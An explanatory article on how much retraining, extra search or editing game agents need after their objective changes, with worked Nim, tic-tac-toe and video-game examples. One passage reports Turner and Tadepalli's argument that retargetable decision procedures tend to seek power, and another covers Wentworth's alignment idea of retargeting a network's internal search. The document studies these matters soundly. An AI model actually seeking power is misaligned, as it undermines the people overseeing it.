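# Measuring how much retraining a game agent needs after its objective is changed

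## Game agents, their objectives and three ways of choosing a move

A game agent is a program that chooses moves in a game. Its objective is the rule that determines how good each outcome is. In chess, for example, a win is better than a draw, and a draw is better than a loss. People build or train most agents for a single objective. If someone later changes it, for instance so that the player who would have won now loses, the old moves may be useless or harmful. Retargeting means making a trained agent pursue the new objective while keeping as much of the agent as possible. The retargeting effort is the amount of further training, extra search or internal editing this takes. No single study appears to measure all three on all the main kinds of agent, so the evidence comes from different groups working on different games.

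An example from Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows why it is worth measuring how much retraining an agent needs. Shah described two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses the position and the rules to work out the best move by looking ahead to finished games. The other looks up each position in a stored table of moves. Both make the same moves, so an observer could not tell them apart. If the rule for winning is then reversed, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the program that looks ahead still plays perfectly, but the one with the table loses to any half-competent opponent. Shah used the example to argue that calling an agent goal-directed means predicting that, in new circumstances, it will do what would best achieve its goal.

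The comparison is slightly uneven, because the program that looks ahead receives the new rule and the table cannot take it as input. This unevenness is also what makes the comparison interesting, since of the two, only the program that looks ahead uses the objective while playing.

### A game with five matches

"Baby Nim", a game used in Pomona College's *Adversarial search* lecture slides, is smaller than tic-tac-toe but enough to explain the vocabulary. Two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the pile starts with five matches.

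The state is the situation in which a player must choose, here the number of matches left and whose turn it is. An action is a legal move, either taking one match or taking two. The reward is the number that conveys the objective to the agent, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 while the game continues. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function estimates how well things will go from a state, under a given objective and way of playing. With three matches left, the value is −1 for the player whose turn it is if both sides play well, because taking one leaves two, taking two leaves one, and the opponent can take all the remaining matches in either case. The right move with five matches is therefore to take two, leaving three.

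Now reverse the rule, so that whoever takes the last match loses.

| Matches left | Winning move if the last match wins | Winning move if the last match loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | take 1 | none |
| 2 | take 2 | take 1 |
| 3 | none | take 2 |
| 4 | take 1 | none |
| 5 | take 2 | take 1 |

No state has a move that wins under both rules. Reversing the objective flips the sign of the value in three of the five states. In the other two, with two or five matches left, the player to move wins under either rule but needs a different move under each. The values don't all flip because the opponent's aims have changed too, and a value function depends on how both sides play. An agent that kept its old value function and multiplied it by −1 would therefore misjudge those two states.

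Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its policy or its value estimates from rewards. Most of the agents discussed here train by playing many games and adjusting the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine its output), either to make actions that led to reward more likely or to bring the network's predictions closer to the results. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, here with rewards from the new objective. A fine-tuned Nim player would start with its habit of taking two out of five and lose games until it unlearned that habit. A player trained from scratch would have nothing to unlearn, but it is not obvious in advance which of the two would learn the new objective sooner.

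### Search, guided search and no search

Pure tree search chooses a move by exploring future positions using the rules of the game and no learned network. Its textbook form is minimax, which Pomona College's slides write as a short recursion. The recursion returns the score if the game has ended, the highest value among the possible next positions if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. The program runs it on each possible next position, searching down to finished games and passing their scores back up. Only the line of code that scores a finished game contains the objective, and the program runs that line during play, so swapping +1 and −1 there makes the Nim player facing five matches take one instead of two on its very next move. In a game as large as chess, no program can search every continuation to the end, so programmers add estimates for unfinished positions,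 and those estimates can still reflect the old objective.

Network-guided search also builds a tree of moves, but uses a trained network to choose which ones to explore. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, shogi and Go. For each position, its network estimates how the game will end and gives every legal move a prior, which is the probability it assigns to that move before any search. The program then runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows moves, favouring those with a high prior, good results so far and few earlier visits, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program passes the evaluation back up the path. After the last simulation, the program plays a move that the search visited often, usually the most visited one. The objective is in both the rules, which score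 any finished game that a simulation reaches, and the network's weights, which produce the priors and evaluations and were trained on games played to win. If someone reverses the rule for winning without retraining the network, the search scores finished games correctly, but the priors and evaluations still reflect the old objective. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, also replaces the rules inside the search with a learned model, so even more of the objective is in the weights.

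A model-free agent chooses a move without simulating anything. Its network maps the position directly to a probability for each action, or to an estimate of each action's value, and the agent acts on that output. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a 2020 essay, defines model-free learning as learning only from direct experience, without a model of the environment. The objective is present in the rewards during training, but no part of the program computes it afterwards. If the objective is changed, the agent therefore keeps playing as before until someone retrains it or alters its weights.

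The same essay links the distinction to psychology, through Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Psychologists call behaviour habitual when a stimulus triggers it more or less automatically, and goal-directed when knowledge of its consequences controls it. A rat may learn by repetition which way to turn at each junction of a maze, or it may learn the layout and where the food is. According to the textbook, an advantage of goal-directed control is that the animal can change its behaviour quickly when the environment starts to respond differently to its actions. The essay also cautions that a table filled in by hand, like Shah's, is a poor stand-in for a model-free agent, because habits adapt too, only more slowly and by other means. A model-free agent can't change quickly, and experiments are needed to measure how slowly it does change.

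The boundaries between these kinds of agent are not sharp either. A comment under *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* classifies AlphaZero without its tree search as model-free, but still calls it "fairly goal-directed". On that view, the same network changes category when it is paired with a search program, and goal-directedness is a matter of degree.

### From Flint's robot to Wentworth's proposal

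Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) proposes comparing systems partly by how easily they can be given a new target. Its definition of optimization is meant to cover computer programs, living things and plain physical processes. An optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed. Flint compares such systems on three properties: how much disturbance they withstand (robustness), how cleanly they divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized (duality), and retargetability. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can turn it into an optimizing system with a different set of targets.

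Flint's examples vary in how easily they can be retargeted. A robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot is retargetable, since changing a few key memory registers would make it move the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley generally is not, because no microscopic change will make it roll to another place. A tree falls in between, because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require modifying the genetic code in all of its cells at once. Flint also imagined a robot that tries to get a ball to the lowest point of a valley. Flipping the sign of some critical computations in its code would make it carry the ball to the highest point just as persistently, which is very nearly the same change as reversing the rule in tic-tac-toe.

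Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later applied the word "retargetable" to decision-making procedures in general. They argued that many procedures have this property and that it alone is enough to produce a tendency to seek power, which is partly why it interests people who work on AI safety.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), based a proposal on this property. Wentworth (2022) summarized it as "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The proposal assumes that the trained system contains an internal concept matching something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends, and that training has produced a general-purpose search process inside the system that accepts many different goals. If both assumptions hold, an engineer with good enough tools for reading a network's internals would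 find the concept and the search, then rewire the search to aim at the concept. Wentworth granted that either assumption could fail and that somebody would still have to pick the right target. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, his plan for alignment still ended in retargeting the search.

AlphaZero's search is hand-written code outside the network. Wentworth had in mind a search that training builds inside the weights, where nobody has labelled the goal. The main dispute in the discussion under his post applies to both. Shah doubted that search accounts for most of a capable system's success. A system might compare ten plans, or a million, and succeed mainly because of whatever process produced those plans. His example was A*, a route-finding algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which paths to extend. Retargeting it means changing both the goal and the estimate,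 and nobody may know how to write the new estimate. Wentworth replied that such estimates often depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, is a useful estimate for any pair of start and end points.

Another participant replied with the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search could be given a new goal, such as maximizing the largest number of pawns it ever holds, but the specialized knowledge that makes the search fast is about winning and would be little help, and its tables of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. For a board game, the disagreement is about how much of what a network has learned concerns the game itself and how much concerns winning it. Hardly anything in the Nim table above carries over to a new objective except the legal moves, whereas an agent in a maze with a new exit can still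 use what it learned about the walls. Measuring how much retraining an agent needs would give direct evidence of where chess or Go falls between these two cases, which argument alone will not settle.

### Why measure a cost

Flint phrased retargetability as a yes-or-no question of whether a microscopic change alone can give the system a new target. This test barely distinguishes between software systems, because every change to a computer's memory is physically microscopic. Overwriting an entire stored table would pass as easily as flipping one sign. Flint's own examples already depend on the number of changes. The tree is harder to retarget than the robot because it must be altered in more places. In his conclusion, he also writes of "the extent to which" a system can be transformed.

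The two programs in the puzzle need different numbers of edits. The searching Nim player needs a new score for finished games. The table needs new entries for two and five matches, and for three as well unless the move stored there happens to be right. With five matches the difference is small. But a table for tic-tac-toe has thousands of positions, and one for chess would have more than any computer could store, while the edit to the search stays about as small as before. The searching player must compute its moves afresh each time, however, so a small edit can go with a lot of computation. It therefore helps to measure training, search and editing separately, each in its own unit.

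A graded measure can also record partial results, which a plain yes or no would misdescribe. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a 2025 write-up of preliminary research inspired by Wentworth's proposal, describes an attempt to find and redirect a general capacity for goal-directed reasoning inside a small trained agent. The attempt failed, but it did reveal "partially-retargetable goal-specific reflexes".

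Shah's two programs raise the question behind the measurements, which is whether an agent represents winning, meaning that something inside it stands for the objective and guides its choice of moves, or only has a policy that training selected because it won. One commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* objected that goal-directed behaviour must have gone into making the table, since something had to pick out those moves. The reply in the thread accepted this but added that such a goal "need not be internal to the AI system". The first column of winning moves in the Nim table is an example. Somebody who wanted to take the last match worked out those moves, and a program that has only the moves plays just as well until the objective changes to avoiding the last match.

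## How the cost of a changed objective is defined and counted

To measure retargeting cost, an experimenter trains an agent on one objective, A, until its play stops improving, then replaces A with a new objective, B, without changing anything else about the game. The experimenter gives the agent increasing amounts of one resource, such as training games, and at regular intervals measures its average score under B over a set of test games. The agent must not learn during the test games, because that training would go uncounted. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) describes freezing the agent's weights, any internal model of its environment and its store of past experience.

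### Changing the objective and nothing else

A game's dynamics are the rules that determine which moves are legal and what each one does. Changing them is different from changing the objective, but research on transfer (using what an agent learned on one task to help it learn another) often does both. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, illustrate these differences with a standard test in which an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. A stronger motor or a more slippery slope changes the dynamics. Moving the goal changes the objective, as does replacing the reward of −1 per time step with one based on the distance to the goal. Only seven of the about forty methods tabulated in their survey use tasks that differ in reward or goal alone. Board game variants also change both. In losing chess, for example, players try to get rid of their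 own pieces, but captures are compulsory, so the legal moves change along with the aim.

A larger version of the match game shows why this is a problem. The heap has 21 stones, players take up to three at a time, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player can win by always leaving a multiple of four, because whatever the opponent takes next, the player can take enough to make the two moves total four. An agent could store the winning move for each heap size in a table.

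If players may now take up to four stones, and whoever takes the last stone still wins, the winning strategy is to leave a multiple of five. Of the 17 heap sizes from which the player to move can win, nine had a different winning move under the old rules, four had none, and four had the same one.

If the legal moves stay the same but the player who takes the last stone loses, a player wins by always leaving one more stone than a multiple of four. The player to move can win from 15 heap sizes. Under the old objective, ten of these had a different winning move and five had none. The new objective therefore forces at least ten corrections to the table, compared with at least nine for the new dynamics. A reader could not tell from these two counts alone which agent had been given a new objective.

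To an agent that learns by playing, the opponent's replies are part of how the game responds to its moves, so the game also changes if the opponent starts playing for B. A fixed opponent, such as a program that moves at random, avoids this second change but is a weak test of skill. A strong opponent that plays for B is a better test. Either choice is defensible as long as every agent in the comparison faces the same opponents.

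### A normalised score

Raw scores are hard to compare between games, or between objectives within a game. It helps to put them on a scale from the old agent's play to the play of an agent that never learned A. Let J_B(n) be the agent's average score under B after n units of the resource. J_B(0) is the unaltered agent's score, and J_B* is the score of an agent of the same kind trained on B from the start. The normalised score is

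S(n) = (J_B(n) − J_B(0)) / (J_B* − J_B(0)).

S is 0 for an agent that scores the same as it did before retraining and 1 for one that scores as well as the reference agent. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves S unchanged. S can fall below 0 if retraining makes play worse at first, or rise above 1 if having learned A helps the agent.

Wan and colleagues compare an agent's average score with that of the optimal policy, which can only be computed in small environments. Nobody can compute it for chess or Go, so the comparison there has to use a reference agent of the same kind as the one being tested. A weak kind of agent can then reach S = 1 while playing badly. S = 1 is also harder to reach if the reference agent trains for longer, so the results should include its training budget and the raw scores.

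The choice of test positions also matters. If whoever takes the last stone loses, and the agent always moves first with 21 stones against a perfect opponent, it starts from a lost position. The old agent and the reference agent then both score −1, so S is zero divided by zero. A better test starts the agent once from each of the 15 heap sizes it can win. If the opponent exploits every mistake, and the old table lists "take one" wherever it had no winning move under the old objective, the old table loses all 15 games and a correct table wins them all, so S is the share of games won.

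If we correct those 15 entries one at a time, starting with the smallest heaps, the agent wins one more game after each correction and S rises steadily. If we start with the largest heaps, S is still 0 after twelve corrections, because the opponent can always steer the game to a heap of two, three or four stones, where the table is still wrong. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing inside an agent has changed.

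### Training cost, search cost and starting again

The training cost is the smallest number of further training steps or games after which S stays at or above a chosen level, say 0.9. S must stay there because scores fluctuate, and an agent may reach the level once and then fall below it. If S never stays at or above the level, the experiment shows only that the cost exceeds the training the agent was given.

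Researchers who study transfer call this kind of measure time to threshold, and Taylor and Stone point out that the threshold can be arbitrary. One agent may reach a threshold of 0.5 sooner than another but take longer to reach 0.9. Using several thresholds gives a fairer comparison, but it produces a curve instead of a single number.

For the search cost, the weights stay frozen, the line of code that scores finished games changes to B, and n is the number of simulations per move. J_B(0) still refers to the unaltered agent, not to a search with no simulations. The reference agent also needs a stated number of simulations, since it may play better with more. A model-free agent has no search cost because it does not search.

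Retraining happens once, but extra search is repeated at every move. If retraining takes T units of computation and the extra search takes s units per move, retraining uses less total computation after T/s moves. An agent that will play only a handful of games might as well search more, but one that will play millions should probably be retrained.

Neither number is enough to tell whether keeping the old agent was worthwhile, so the experimenter also trains a fresh agent of the same kind on B and records when it reaches the same raw score. If the fresh agent takes 8 million steps and the old one takes 2 million, retargeting has saved 75% of the training. The saving can be negative. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) uses the term "negative transfer" for cases where reused knowledge makes learning worse than starting from scratch.

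Reversing an objective is a good way to look for negative transfer. If the stone game is changed so that whoever takes the last stone loses, an agent that played the original game perfectly will, before retraining, lose every game it used to win, while a player who moves at random will still win sometimes by leaving the last stone to the opponent.

Taylor and Stone call the difference in initial performance the jumpstart, which is negative here. They also note that the jumpstart does not measure the learning that follows, so the old agent could still overtake the beginner.

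They discuss three other measures:

- Asymptotic performance compares how well agents play in the end, with and without transfer. It can be hard to tell when an agent has stopped improving.
- Total reward is the area under the learning curve, so it depends on how long training lasts.
- The transfer ratio is the area with transfer minus the area without it, divided by the area without it.

Unlike S, the transfer ratio has the defect of changing when the same constant is added to every score. With areas of 1,000 and 500, the ratio is 1. If both agents received one extra point after each of 500 games, whatever the result, the areas would be 1,500 and 1,000 and the ratio would fall to 0.5, although neither agent played any differently. Taylor and Stone found drawbacks in every measure and recommended using several together.

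They also ask whether the original training should count. Most of the methods in their survey leave it out, treating it as already spent. That is reasonable when the agent already exists and the question is how much training it takes to change it. But a count that leaves out the original training can't show that learning A first takes less training than learning B directly. If the agent above had also spent 8 million steps on A, learning A and then B would take 10 million steps, against 8 million for learning B directly.

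### How far apart the objectives are

Whether 2 million steps of retraining is high or low may depend on how much of the agent's play had to change. In the stone game, none of the old winning moves still win after the objective is reversed. Reversing the objective changes far fewer of the winning moves in Nim with several heaps, where a player may take any number of stones from one heap per turn.

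Suppose there are three heaps, of up to three, four and five stones. The winning method is to leave an even number of 1s in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the right move is to take two stones from the first heap, leaving 001, 100 and 101. This move is right whether taking the last stone wins or loses. The two rules call for different moves only when exactly one heap has two or more stones. The player should then reduce that heap to one stone or none, whichever leaves an even number of single stones if taking the last stone wins, or an odd number if it loses.

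| | One heap of up to 21, take 1 to 3 | Three heaps of up to 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-empty positions | 21 | 119 |
| Player to move can win when the last stone loses | 15 | 101 |
| … and had a different winning move before | 10 | 36 |
| … and had no winning move before | 5 | 3 |
| … and keeps the same winning moves | 0 | 62 |

A program that searches to the end of the game still needs only one changed line for either reversal, while a table needs at least 10 changed entries with one heap and 36 with three. Even so, a much smaller share of the three-heap table is wrong. (The three positions that had no winning move before need no correction, because two single stones are left and the player has no real choice.) If two agents of the same kind learned these games and the one-heap player took longer to retrain relative to a fresh start, it would have had proportionally more to relearn,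 so the difference would not show that its objective was more deeply embedded.

The share of positions that require a new move can also mislead. Here it is only about 30% (36 of 119), but a move reduces only one heap, so any game that begins with two or more heaps of at least two stones must pass through one of those 36. An agent that keeps playing its old moves there loses every game it would previously have won. The measure should therefore weight positions by how often they come up and how much they affect the result.

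Another approach compares the reward functions directly. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why simply subtracting one from the other does not work. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a huge difference but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A tiny reward and its negative are almost identical numerically, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC that avoids this. EPIC first removes bonuses that cancel out along the way and so cannot affect which policy is best. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen distribution of moves, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, while a reward and its exact reversal have a correlation of −1 and so are at the maximum distance, 1. EPIC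 would therefore give a distance of 1 for the reversal in both stone games against a fixed opponent, even though the reversal changes every winning move in one game and leaves most of them unchanged in the other.

STARC, the family of distances that Skalse and colleagues introduced, also takes the environment's dynamics into account. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. It also gives upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, the largest share of the possible score range that an agent can lose by following the other objective. Gleave and colleagues prove only an upper limit for EPIC, and they explain that no distance between rewards can give a lower limit that holds in every environment. If the next state were random whatever the agent did, all policies would score the same, and regret would be zero for any change of objective.

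Skalse and colleagues tested STARC and EPIC on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

If both the old agent and the reference agent play optimally, the regret of the old policy under B is J_B* − J_B(0), the denominator of S. These distances therefore help to predict how badly the old agent will do at first. They were not designed to predict how much training the agent needs to close that gap, and neither paper tests whether they can. Their theory also assumes a single agent in a fixed environment, and Skalse and colleagues leave environments with several agents to future work.

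Two objectives can be called close if an agent can move from one to the other quickly. Carroll and Seppi (2005), in *Task Similarity Measures for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Task Libraries*, proposed transfer time as a measure, along with three others based on policy overlap, learned action values and rewards. They found that none was best in every case. Visús and colleagues suggest that the gain from reuse could in some ways be the best measure of similarity, although it is usually known too late to help choose which task to transfer from.

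If the closeness of objectives A and B is measured by how quickly an agent retrains, it is circular to then explain quick retraining by their closeness. Measuring the overlap between the best policies for A and B avoids this circularity and is closest to what the stone games illustrate. In a large game, this overlap has to be estimated by training a separate agent on each objective and comparing their moves in a sample of positions.

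### Why every measured cost is an upper bound

An experiment measures the cost of retargeting an agent by one particular method. Another method may need less, so the result is only an upper bound on the lowest possible cost. For example, correcting the table for the 21-stone game entry by entry takes at least ten changes, but a single change to how the program reads the table is enough. When whoever takes the last stone loses, a player can ignore that stone and try to take the last of the others. A program that looks up the heap size minus one will therefore play the new game perfectly with the table's entries unchanged. With one stone left there is nothing to look up, but the only legal move is to take it.

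The amount of retraining depends on the method in the same way. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) trained Sarsa, a model-free method, in a small gridworld and then changed the reward for reaching one of two goals. They measured adaptation by LoCA regret, which is the training time lost, weighted by the failure rate. With their usual step size, which controls how much the agent adjusts after each experience, the regret was about 14,900 steps. With a step size ten times smaller, it was about 134,800 steps, roughly nine times as many for the same change of objective.

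Much of this difference also appears in the from-scratch baseline. Without any earlier training, Sarsa's regret on the new task was about 30,100 steps with the usual step size and 284,000 with the smaller one. Earlier training cut the regret by a factor of 2.0 in one case and 2.1 in the other. These results come from one method in one gridworld, but they are a good reason to report the saving alongside the raw cost. A better way of training the fresh agent would shrink the saving, so it is not a bound in either direction.

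An agent may also fail to adapt for reasons that are easy to fix. Wan and colleagues mention methods that explore less or take smaller learning steps as training goes on, and so respond less to any change in the reward. Tuning or a minor modification might help. Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A need for more retraining might reflect this loss more than the effect of the old objective. Edit size, however it is counted, similarly depends on how well someone searched for the edit.

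A low count of retraining games is more conclusive than a high one. If an agent plays well for the new objective after a thousand games, then a thousand games are enough. If it still plays badly after a billion, a better training method might succeed in far fewer. Comparing agents is harder still, because each count is only an upper bound on the games an agent needs, and a gap between two counts may only show that someone tuned one agent more carefully. A fair comparison gives both agents the same tuning effort, preferably on changes of objective other than the one being tested.

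Wan and colleagues raise a different objection to counting the amount of retraining. They wanted to know whether an agent uses a learned model to adapt, and they argue that the amount is weak evidence of this, because better internal representations or better exploration also speed up retraining. They therefore replaced the graded measure with a yes-or-no test. Their objection is sound for that question, but it has less force when the goal is to measure how much retraining an agent needs, since the retraining has to be done whatever makes it fast or slow. Even then, if a planning agent retrains faster than a model-free one, the difference can be attributed to planning only if the two agents are otherwise much alike.

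## Pure tree search: changing the rule that scores finished games

Pure tree search has no learned weights to correct, so it should be the easiest kind of agent to retarget. A late position in tic-tac-toe, the game played by Shah's two programs, is small enough to check this step by step. X moves next:

```
X X .
O O .
. O X
```

Minimax tries each of X's three moves, then every reply, until each line of play ends. Taking the top right square gives X three in a row, which the program scores as +1. If X takes the middle right, O can take the top right, which leads to a draw (0), or the bottom left, which lets X complete the top row (+1). The program scores this move as if O will pick the reply that is worse for X, so the move is worth 0. If X takes the bottom left, O can complete the middle row immediately, so that move is worth −1. The program plays top right because it has the highest score.

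Now suppose that three in a row loses. Only the scores of finished games change. Top right is now worth −1. Middle right is also worth −1, because O will reply at the bottom left and force X to complete a row. The program plays bottom left, which is worth 0, although it was the worst of the three moves under the old rule. The program visits the same eleven positions as before and needs no training.

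### Sampling games instead of searching them all

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) replaces the exhaustive search with many simulated games. In its plain form, each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection. The program follows moves already in its tree. In position s it picks the move a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)), where Q is the move's average result so far, N counts visits, and C sets how strongly the program favours moves it has rarely tried.
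2. Expansion. It adds a new position to the tree.
3. Playout. It plays random moves from there until the game ends.
4. Backpropagation. It passes the result back up the path and updates the averages.

Pure tree search uses the objective only when a game ends. *CADIAPLAYER* (Björnsson and Finnsson, 2009) gives pseudocode for a program of this kind, in which a single line looks up the players' scores and runs only in finished positions.

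The table compares the minimax values of X's three moves with the average results of purely random playouts.

| X's move | Minimax, three in a row wins | Minimax, three in a row loses | Random playouts, three in a row wins | Random playouts, three in a row loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Middle right | 0 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bottom left | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

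Reversing the rule flips the sign of every playout average, because random players make the same moves whatever the objective. As in Nim, not all the minimax values change sign. MCTS estimates start near the playout averages and move towards the minimax values as the tree grows and the selection step favours O's better replies. Here both methods choose the right move under either rule.

They can disagree when one reply matters much more than the others. Suppose the opponent has ten replies to a move, one that wins immediately and nine that lose. Random playouts initially rate the move at 90%, and the average falls only after the program has tried the winning reply repeatedly. Björnsson and Finnsson note that random playouts are informative because the player with the better position wins more often in the long run, but they also name games with only one good move as a problem.

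The constant C may also need adjusting. If the old objective gave scores between 0 and 1 and the new one gives thousands of points, the exploration term becomes negligible unless the programmer rescales the scores or C.

### Programs that receive the objective when the game starts

A change of objective is routine in general game playing, where a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and has to play it without human help. The rules include each player's score for a finished position. For tic-tac-toe, they give X 100 points for a line of Xs and 0 for a line of Os, so an organiser could reverse the objective by swapping the two numbers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, competitors have 5 or 10 minutes to analyse the game and then one minute per move.

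CadiaPlayer, the program Björnsson and Finnsson describe, won the international competition in 2007 and 2008 using simulations, without evaluating unfinished positions. It keeps separate averages for each player because opponents in these games do not always have opposite goals. An experimenter could therefore change one player's objective without changing the other's.

Such a program has learned nothing under an old objective that could help or hurt its play under a new one. It learns some guidance for its playouts as it plays, and must relearn it for each game. In a later paper on CadiaPlayer, Finnsson and Björnsson write that chess-like games had until then proved "quite challenging" for simulation-based general players.

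### When the search stops before the game does

If each position has b legal moves and a game lasts d moves, a full search visits about b^d positions. With roughly 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, chess would require more than 10^120. A chess program therefore searches a limited number of moves ahead and applies an evaluation function to the unfinished positions it reaches. A simple hand-written one might be

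E = 9 × queens + 5 × rooks + 3 × (bishops + knights) + pawns + 0.1 × legal moves,

where each term is the program's number minus the opponent's.

Suppose the player who is checkmated now wins, with the legal moves unchanged. The programmer can reverse the score for checkmate in one line of code. But a six-move search rarely reaches checkmate from an ordinary position, so nearly all the values it compares still come from E. The program would keep collecting pieces and play much as it did before.

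Negating E is not a reliable fix, because extra pieces may still be an advantage under the new rule. In chess problems called selfmates, White must force an unwilling Black to give checkmate, and White often needs many pieces to leave Black no other move. Someone would have to work out new weights or tune them over many games, and those games should count as retraining even though the program contains no neural network.

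Björnsson and Finnsson warn that an agent can pursue "the wrong objectives" if its automatically learned evaluation misses essential features of a game. Walȩdzik and Mańdziuk (2014), in *An Automatically-Generated Evaluation Function in General Game Playing*, built each game's evaluation function from its rules alone and reported very satisfactory results against a plain MCTS baseline. A new objective would still require a new function, but generating it automatically could save the programmer's time.

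### Four objectives in twenty video games

In *Beyond Playing to Win*, Guerrero-Romero, Louis and Perez-Liebana (2017) swapped the evaluation function in five existing agents. They used General Video Game AI, a collection of simple arcade games in which an agent can simulate the results of its actions but is not told the rules or how to win. Only two of the agents build a search tree, OLMCTS (a version of MCTS) and OLETS (which uses no random playouts). Of the other three, one-step lookahead compares the immediate results of each action, random search tries random sequences of actions, and an evolutionary agent improves such sequences by mutation and selection.

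The agents had 40 milliseconds per move and, where possible, looked ten moves ahead. Each one played with four heuristics, or hand-written rules for scoring the positions it simulated:

- Winning gives a very large reward for a win and an equally large penalty for a loss. Otherwise it uses the change in game score.
- Exploration rewards entering places the agent has not visited, and penalises any end to the game, even a win.
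- Discovery rewards finding new kinds of object and interacting with them.
- Estimation rewards gathering evidence about how each interaction affects the score and the chance of winning.

Each of the 20 combinations played the first level of 20 games 20 times, for a total of 8,000 plays. Guerrero-Romero and colleagues measured each heuristic by its own standard.

| Agent | Games won | Level explored | Interactions discovered, relative to the best agent | Squared error of estimates (lower is better) |
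|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 59.0% | 76.9% | 89.0% | 1.086 |
| Random search | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% | 0.528 |
| OLMCTS | 41.5% | 65.6% | 93.5% | 0.338 |
| One-step lookahead | 34.0% | 54.1% | 85.0% | 0.617 |
| Evolutionary | 10.0% | 27.6% | 95.5% | 0.505 |

None of the agents needed retraining, but an agent that did well on one objective could do poorly on another. OLETS ranked first at winning and last at estimation. OLMCTS ranked third with the first three heuristics and first with the last. The evolutionary agent ranked last at winning and exploration but second at both knowledge-gathering tasks.

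The study reports how much of a level the agents explored when told to explore, but not when told to win. Without that starting score, we cannot calculate the normalised score S or tell how much each agent's behaviour changed.

No agent won Camel Race, although running straight to the right is enough to win. Guerrero-Romero and colleagues attribute this to the agents' limited information about the game. The ten-move search limit probably also contributed, since a search that stops before the finishing line never finds a win to score.

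Small differences in these results may be due to chance. For example, OLETS won 65% of its 20 plays of Hungry Birds, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes evaluation in this collection as inherently noisy, because many games contain random events and agents' rewards vary widely.

Later papers changed the objectives again. *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (2019) revised the exploration and discovery heuristics to reward a win instead of penalising it. Another paper with the main title *Beyond Playing to Win* gave one controller several heuristics and evolved weights for them that produced distinct styles of play in four games.

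### Why the search can become more expensive

Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018) provide a better before-and-after comparison in *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*. They ran the same plain MCTS with four objectives in MiniDungeons 2, a game in which a hero crosses a dungeon to reach an exit. The Runner heads for the exit, the Monster Killer tries to kill monsters, the Treasure Collector tries to collect treasure, and the Completionist tries to kill or collect everything. Random playouts rarely reached the end of a map, so the program stopped each one after ten moves and scored the position. The Treasure Collector's score, for example, was 0.7 times the share of treasure collected plus 0.3 times the hero's closeness to the exit, minus 5 if the hero had died.

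Over 50 plays of each of 11 maps, the Treasure Collector picked up 17% of the treasure, compared with 5% for the Runner. The Monster Killer killed 29% of the monsters, compared with 25% for the Runner. Changing the score therefore redirected play without training, but only slightly for killing monsters. All four agents played poorly, reaching the exit in 9% to 13% of plays and using about 280 of the 300 seconds allowed.

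Holmgård and colleagues then replaced the selection formula with one evolved separately for each objective. The Runner now reached the exit every time, in an average of 3.2 seconds instead of 277. The Treasure Collector's share of treasure rose to 35%. If we take 35% as the reference level and count only treasure, changing the objective alone had moved plain search 40% of the way there from the Runner's 5%.

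The evolved Completionist also reached the exit every time, but interacted with only 34% of the objects, less than the Treasure Collector's 41%. Holmgård and colleagues suggest that on maps with about 20 objects, each object added so little to the score that approaching the exit raised the score more. An evaluation function can fail to capture the new objective even when the search follows that function well.

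Two features of an objective can increase the computation a search needs. One is that success is rare in random playouts. In tic-tac-toe, random play from an empty board gives X a win about 58% of the time but ends in a draw only 13% of the time, so a program switched from winning as X to drawing gets far fewer successes. Rarer successes make moves much harder to compare. For the gap between two moves' success rates to be twice its standard error, a program needs about 200 playouts of each move if the rates are 50% and 60%, but about 44,000 if they are 0.5% and 0.6%.

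The new objective may also take more moves to reach, which enlarges the search. MiniDungeons 2 averages about 3.4 moves per position, so there are some 213,000 sequences of ten moves and about 45 billion of twenty. Pruning lets minimax skip moves that cannot affect its choice, but it saves the most work when the program tries good moves first. A move ordering designed for the old objective may try good moves last.

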